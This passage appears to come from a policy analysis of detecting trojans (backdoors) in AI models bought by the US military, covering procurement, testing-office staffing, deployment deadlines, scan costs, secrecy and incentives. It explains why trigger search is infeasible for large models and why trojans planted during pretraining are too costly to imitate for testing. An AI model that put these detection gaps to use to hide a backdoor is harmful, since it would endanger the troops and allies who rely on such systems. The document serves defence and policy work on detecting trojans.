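| Service | How it buys AI | Consequence for a trojan test |
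| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | Mostly as a component of a vehicle, aircraft or other platform | The platform's own office writes the test plan, perhaps without an AI specialist |
| Navy | Through shared software facilities and fast experiments with commercial products | A test could fit into the shared facilities, but experiments that avoid normal buying rules might skip it |
| Air Force | With the help of a detailed guidebook written with MIT | The guidebook is optional, and offices follow it unevenly |

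The first two columns summarise Courtney's findings, and the third is an inference from them. The Army's method matters most for a component like the vehicle recogniser. If the Army buys it as one part of a drone, the drone programme may spend its test budget on engines and radios rather than on the recogniser.

Dependence on one supplier makes a bad test result harder to act on. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a buyer becomes dependent: through the supplier's platform, its data formats, its model technology, and the skills that staff have learned. It cites the US agriculture department, which chose Microsoft's office software even though it was $112 million more expensive than Google's, because switching would have cost even more. A defence ministry in that position might be tempted to explain away a test result that suggested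 a trojan.

Bright and colleagues recommend open model formats, software that can move between cloud providers, and contracts that give the government the weights of any model trained on its data. This advice is more persuasive than their claim that vendor independence does not reduce performance, because several of them work in the defence industry or for the Navy and their case studies give few details.

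The contract terms would let suppliers keep technology they bring to the contract. If a contractor fine-tunes its own private base model on army footage, the army would get the finished recogniser but perhaps not the base model. The laboratory could scan the finished weights, but it couldn't subtract the base model's weights to see what fine-tuning had changed.

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that contractors must keep at least two qualified sources for critical content. A programme with two recognisers could reject a suspect one without losing the capability, but the ministry would then have to scan two models.

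### Thirty days to deploy

The same memorandum calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Courtney writes that authorisation in all three services routinely takes three to six months or longer, although he gives no source for that estimate. In the Army, approval for the office network doesn't carry over to computers in the field, so one model may need several assessments.

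Officials have strong reasons to cut testing when they fall behind. The memorandum orders monthly reports on "deployment velocity" for its main projects. Hegseth has said that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His argument is reasonable, because a unit that waits six months for a better model has to fight with a worse one until then.

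In the illustrative figures for the shared laboratory, the core test takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks, so a full trojan test would not fit into 30 days. If a vendor released a new model every three months, the laboratory would finish testing each one about when the next one came out.

The 30-day period starts at public release, so the simplest remedy is to give the laboratory the finished weights before then. The department could also field a new model for low-risk office work and keep it out of intelligence and targeting systems until the scan is complete.

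As another shortcut, Courtney suggests authorising a platform such as GenAI.mil once instead of authorising every model on it. That would save a lot of time, but a new model could then reach users without anyone examining its weights. Platform approval would be safer if each new set of weights still needed its own scan.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in December 2025 that weapons programmes involve testers from the start and test repeatedly during development. For a trojan test, that would mean building the reference models while the contractor is still fine-tuning the real one. The Defense Department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

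### The people who oversee testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions. It doesn't scan models, but it has the standing to object if a service fields a system after a poor trial. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 2025) cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and, at least temporarily, ended its contractor support. The order describes the lost functions as redundant or not required by law, and claims the cuts will save more than $300 million a year.

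The office has since regained some posts. The civilian totals below come from adding up the breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cut are higher. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, and a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for 126 civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of "nearly 100" posts, which fits the figure of 126.

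The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173. Staff told GAO that they had received extra programmes, some in areas they didn't know well, and that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. According to the letter, only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that route were on the oversight list in February 2026.

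This evidence comes largely from people whose office had shrunk. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer, since the services still run the tests. Congress asked the office itself to report on the effects, but as of May 2026 the office had missed the deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

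The cyber assessment posts matter most for trojans, and their staffing has nearly recovered. But nine people are very few for a department this size, and someone who can attack a computer network does not necessarily know how to search a model's weights.

The department's AI office, whose chief must lead the team that assesses major AI systems, has also lost experienced people. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in December that the chief was leaving and described an exodus of senior and technical staff. Another DefenseScoop report lists the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance among those who had left. Congress could fund more posts, but new employees would need time to learn the work, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

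### What a scan would cost

Scans of TrojAI's smaller models took anywhere from minutes to 50 hours, and language models are harder because the search is so much larger. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose a tester wanted to try all 27 trillion three-word triggers from a vocabulary of 30,000 words on a model with a trillion weights, using prompts of 20 tokens. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need

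$$\frac{(27 \times 10^{12}) \times 20 \times 2 \times 10^{12}}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds}$$

Searching one model for triggers this way would take 750 million hours of processor time. At $3 an hour, the search would cost over $2 billion, and it would still miss a four-word trigger. BAIT avoids this search, but only for trojans with a fixed output.

Reference models are the other large expense. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. On the same assumptions, these are the computing costs of the 299 trojaned models needed to demonstrate a 99% catch rate:

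| How the laboratory plants the trojans | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | $300 | $37,000 |
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | $450 million | $56 billion |

These are rough estimates that leave out salaries, storage and failed attempts. Even if the real costs were ten times higher, a laboratory could afford to imitate a dishonest contractor who plants a trojan by fine-tuning. Imitating someone who poisons the original training data of a large base model would be too expensive.

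A cheaper substitute is to continue training a published base model on poisoned text. The laboratory would have to show that its detector works as well on these imitations as on models that had a trojan from the start of training. It cannot assume this, because TrojAI's detectors often did poorly on models from another round.

Who pays for trojan scans depends on how the scanning is organised. A contractor that funds its own scan will probably add the cost to its price, and a small firm may not be able to fund one at all. A central laboratory would spread the cost across users. Courtney gives no cost estimate for the certification board he proposes, which he acknowledges as a limitation.

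### Secrecy

An enemy could learn from a targeting system's test report what the system looks for and how to fool it, so a ministry has good reason to classify the report. But Bright and colleagues point out that classification limits what programmes can learn from one another, and that security clearances shrink the pool of firms and specialists who can do the work. The Pentagon's test office has also lost some of its secure workspace, which GAO says has made oversight of classified programmes harder.

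Most of the harm from keeping a trojan secret falls on other users. If the army finds a trojan in its recogniser and classifies the discovery, the navy or an ally may go on using the same base model, and the supplier won't know that it needs fixing.

A short unclassified alert could solve much of this by giving the hash of the affected weights and the name of the base model, while leaving out the trigger, the mission and the detector. Any ally with a bill of materials could then check whether it had the same component. The alert would also warn the attacker, so a ministry might first want to tell allies in private.

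American law already has a comparable arrangement for weapons tests. If the test office's annual report to Congress is classified, its director must also supply an unclassified version. In their letter, members of Congress complain that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, and they ask why. If such removals become normal practice, outsiders will find it harder to learn about any kind of test failure.

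TrojAI's public models and scores show how much of this work can be open. Researchers outside the programme used the data, although outside participation was lower than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

### Why a programme manager might not look

A detector might catch 90% of trojans and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, a manager who scans a single model with this detector has a 0.09% chance of catching a trojan and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The false alarm could delay the programme for weeks. No trojan has been publicly confirmed in a military system, so the manager would struggle to justify that delay to a superior.

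Incentives also favour speed. Bright and colleagues describe new acquisition executives whose pay depends partly on how fast they deliver, along with competition and mission outcomes. Under the January memorandum, future funding for AI projects depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. A model with a dormant trojan could do very well on both measures.

Courtney proposes making adversarial security testing a mandatory stage of every AI programme, so that the manager no longer decides whether to do it. He points out that the department's testing manual and the security framework ordered by Congress are separate, so a system could pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack. A mandatory stage would work better if a central budget paid for it and the time spent investigating an alarm didn't count against the programme's deadline.

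### Should the money go elsewhere?

A sceptic could accept everything known about trojans and still object to spending much on them. AI systems often fail for ordinary reasons, such as bad weather or unfamiliar terrain, and attackers regularly steal passwords and exploit unpatched software. Test offices have lost staff, so a month spent looking for a trojan that probably isn't there would take time away from more likely faults. Courtney himself quotes NIST's assessment that attacks on AI outnumber and overpower the available mitigations, which is reason to doubt that a scan would find anything.

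The cost of scanning is large enough to matter. Demarest cites a GAO count of more than 685 AI projects across the department, and the number has probably grown since 2024. If each project needed one scan at a made-up price of $200,000, and each false alarm cost $1 million to resolve, the total would be about $171 million.

Much of the work of guarding against trojans also helps with ordinary security and reliability problems. Hashes and access logs protect against ordinary intruders, and trials with false labels show how analysts cope with any kind of error. Reese and colleagues also found that some trojan-detection methods can reveal accidental flaws, such as a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. But ordinary reliability tests can't replace a trojan scan, because the attacker designs the trojan to pass them.

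The scan itself still has to be worth its price. If a scan costs $C$, a false alarm has probability $f$ and costs $A$ to resolve, and the detector catches a share $s$ of trojans that would each cause a loss $L$, the scan breaks even when the chance that the model has a trojan which an attacker will actually use is roughly

$$\pi^* \approx \frac{C + fA}{sL}$$

With the same made-up costs and a 5% false-alarm rate:

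| Loss if the trojan works | Break-even chance if the detector catches 90% | Break-even chance if it catches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2 |
| $500 million | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 200 |

The sceptic is right about most systems. Few people would put the chance of a usable trojan in a logistics tool as high as 1 in 18. But scanning a small image model that helps to choose targets looks worthwhile even if trojans are very rare. Current detectors can barely examine a large language model, so the ministry would probably do more good by spending the money on limiting what the model can do. Even when a scan would break even, a ministry with a fixed budget should still compare it with the best ordinary test it would have to give up.

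### Which obstacles could go first?

The table ranks the obstacles from easiest to hardest to remove.

| Obstacle | Who bears the cost now | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak incentives to look | Troops who receive unscanned models | Policy: a mandatory scan for high-risk systems, paid for centrally |
| Contract terms | Later users, who need a legal review | Policy: a standard testing clause in new contracts |
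| Secrecy about failures | Allies and other programmes | Policy: unclassified alerts |
| Fielding deadlines | Officials who must approve models in a hurry | Policy and money: earlier access to weights, and a permanent laboratory |
| Shortage of testers | Remaining staff | Money, and time for training |
| Closed weights | Buyers who have only an interface | Policy, if vendors agree |
| Testing large base models | Everyone who builds on them | New science |

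Closed weights rank near the bottom of these obstacles because access alone would achieve little, though this ranking is debatable. A government that buys in bulk could make inspection a condition of sale next year, and some vendors would probably accept. But if a vendor opened its largest model to a laboratory, the laboratory would have no detector with a measured error rate at that size. It would also have no affordable way to build the reference models needed to measure a detector's error rate on trojans planted during the original training.
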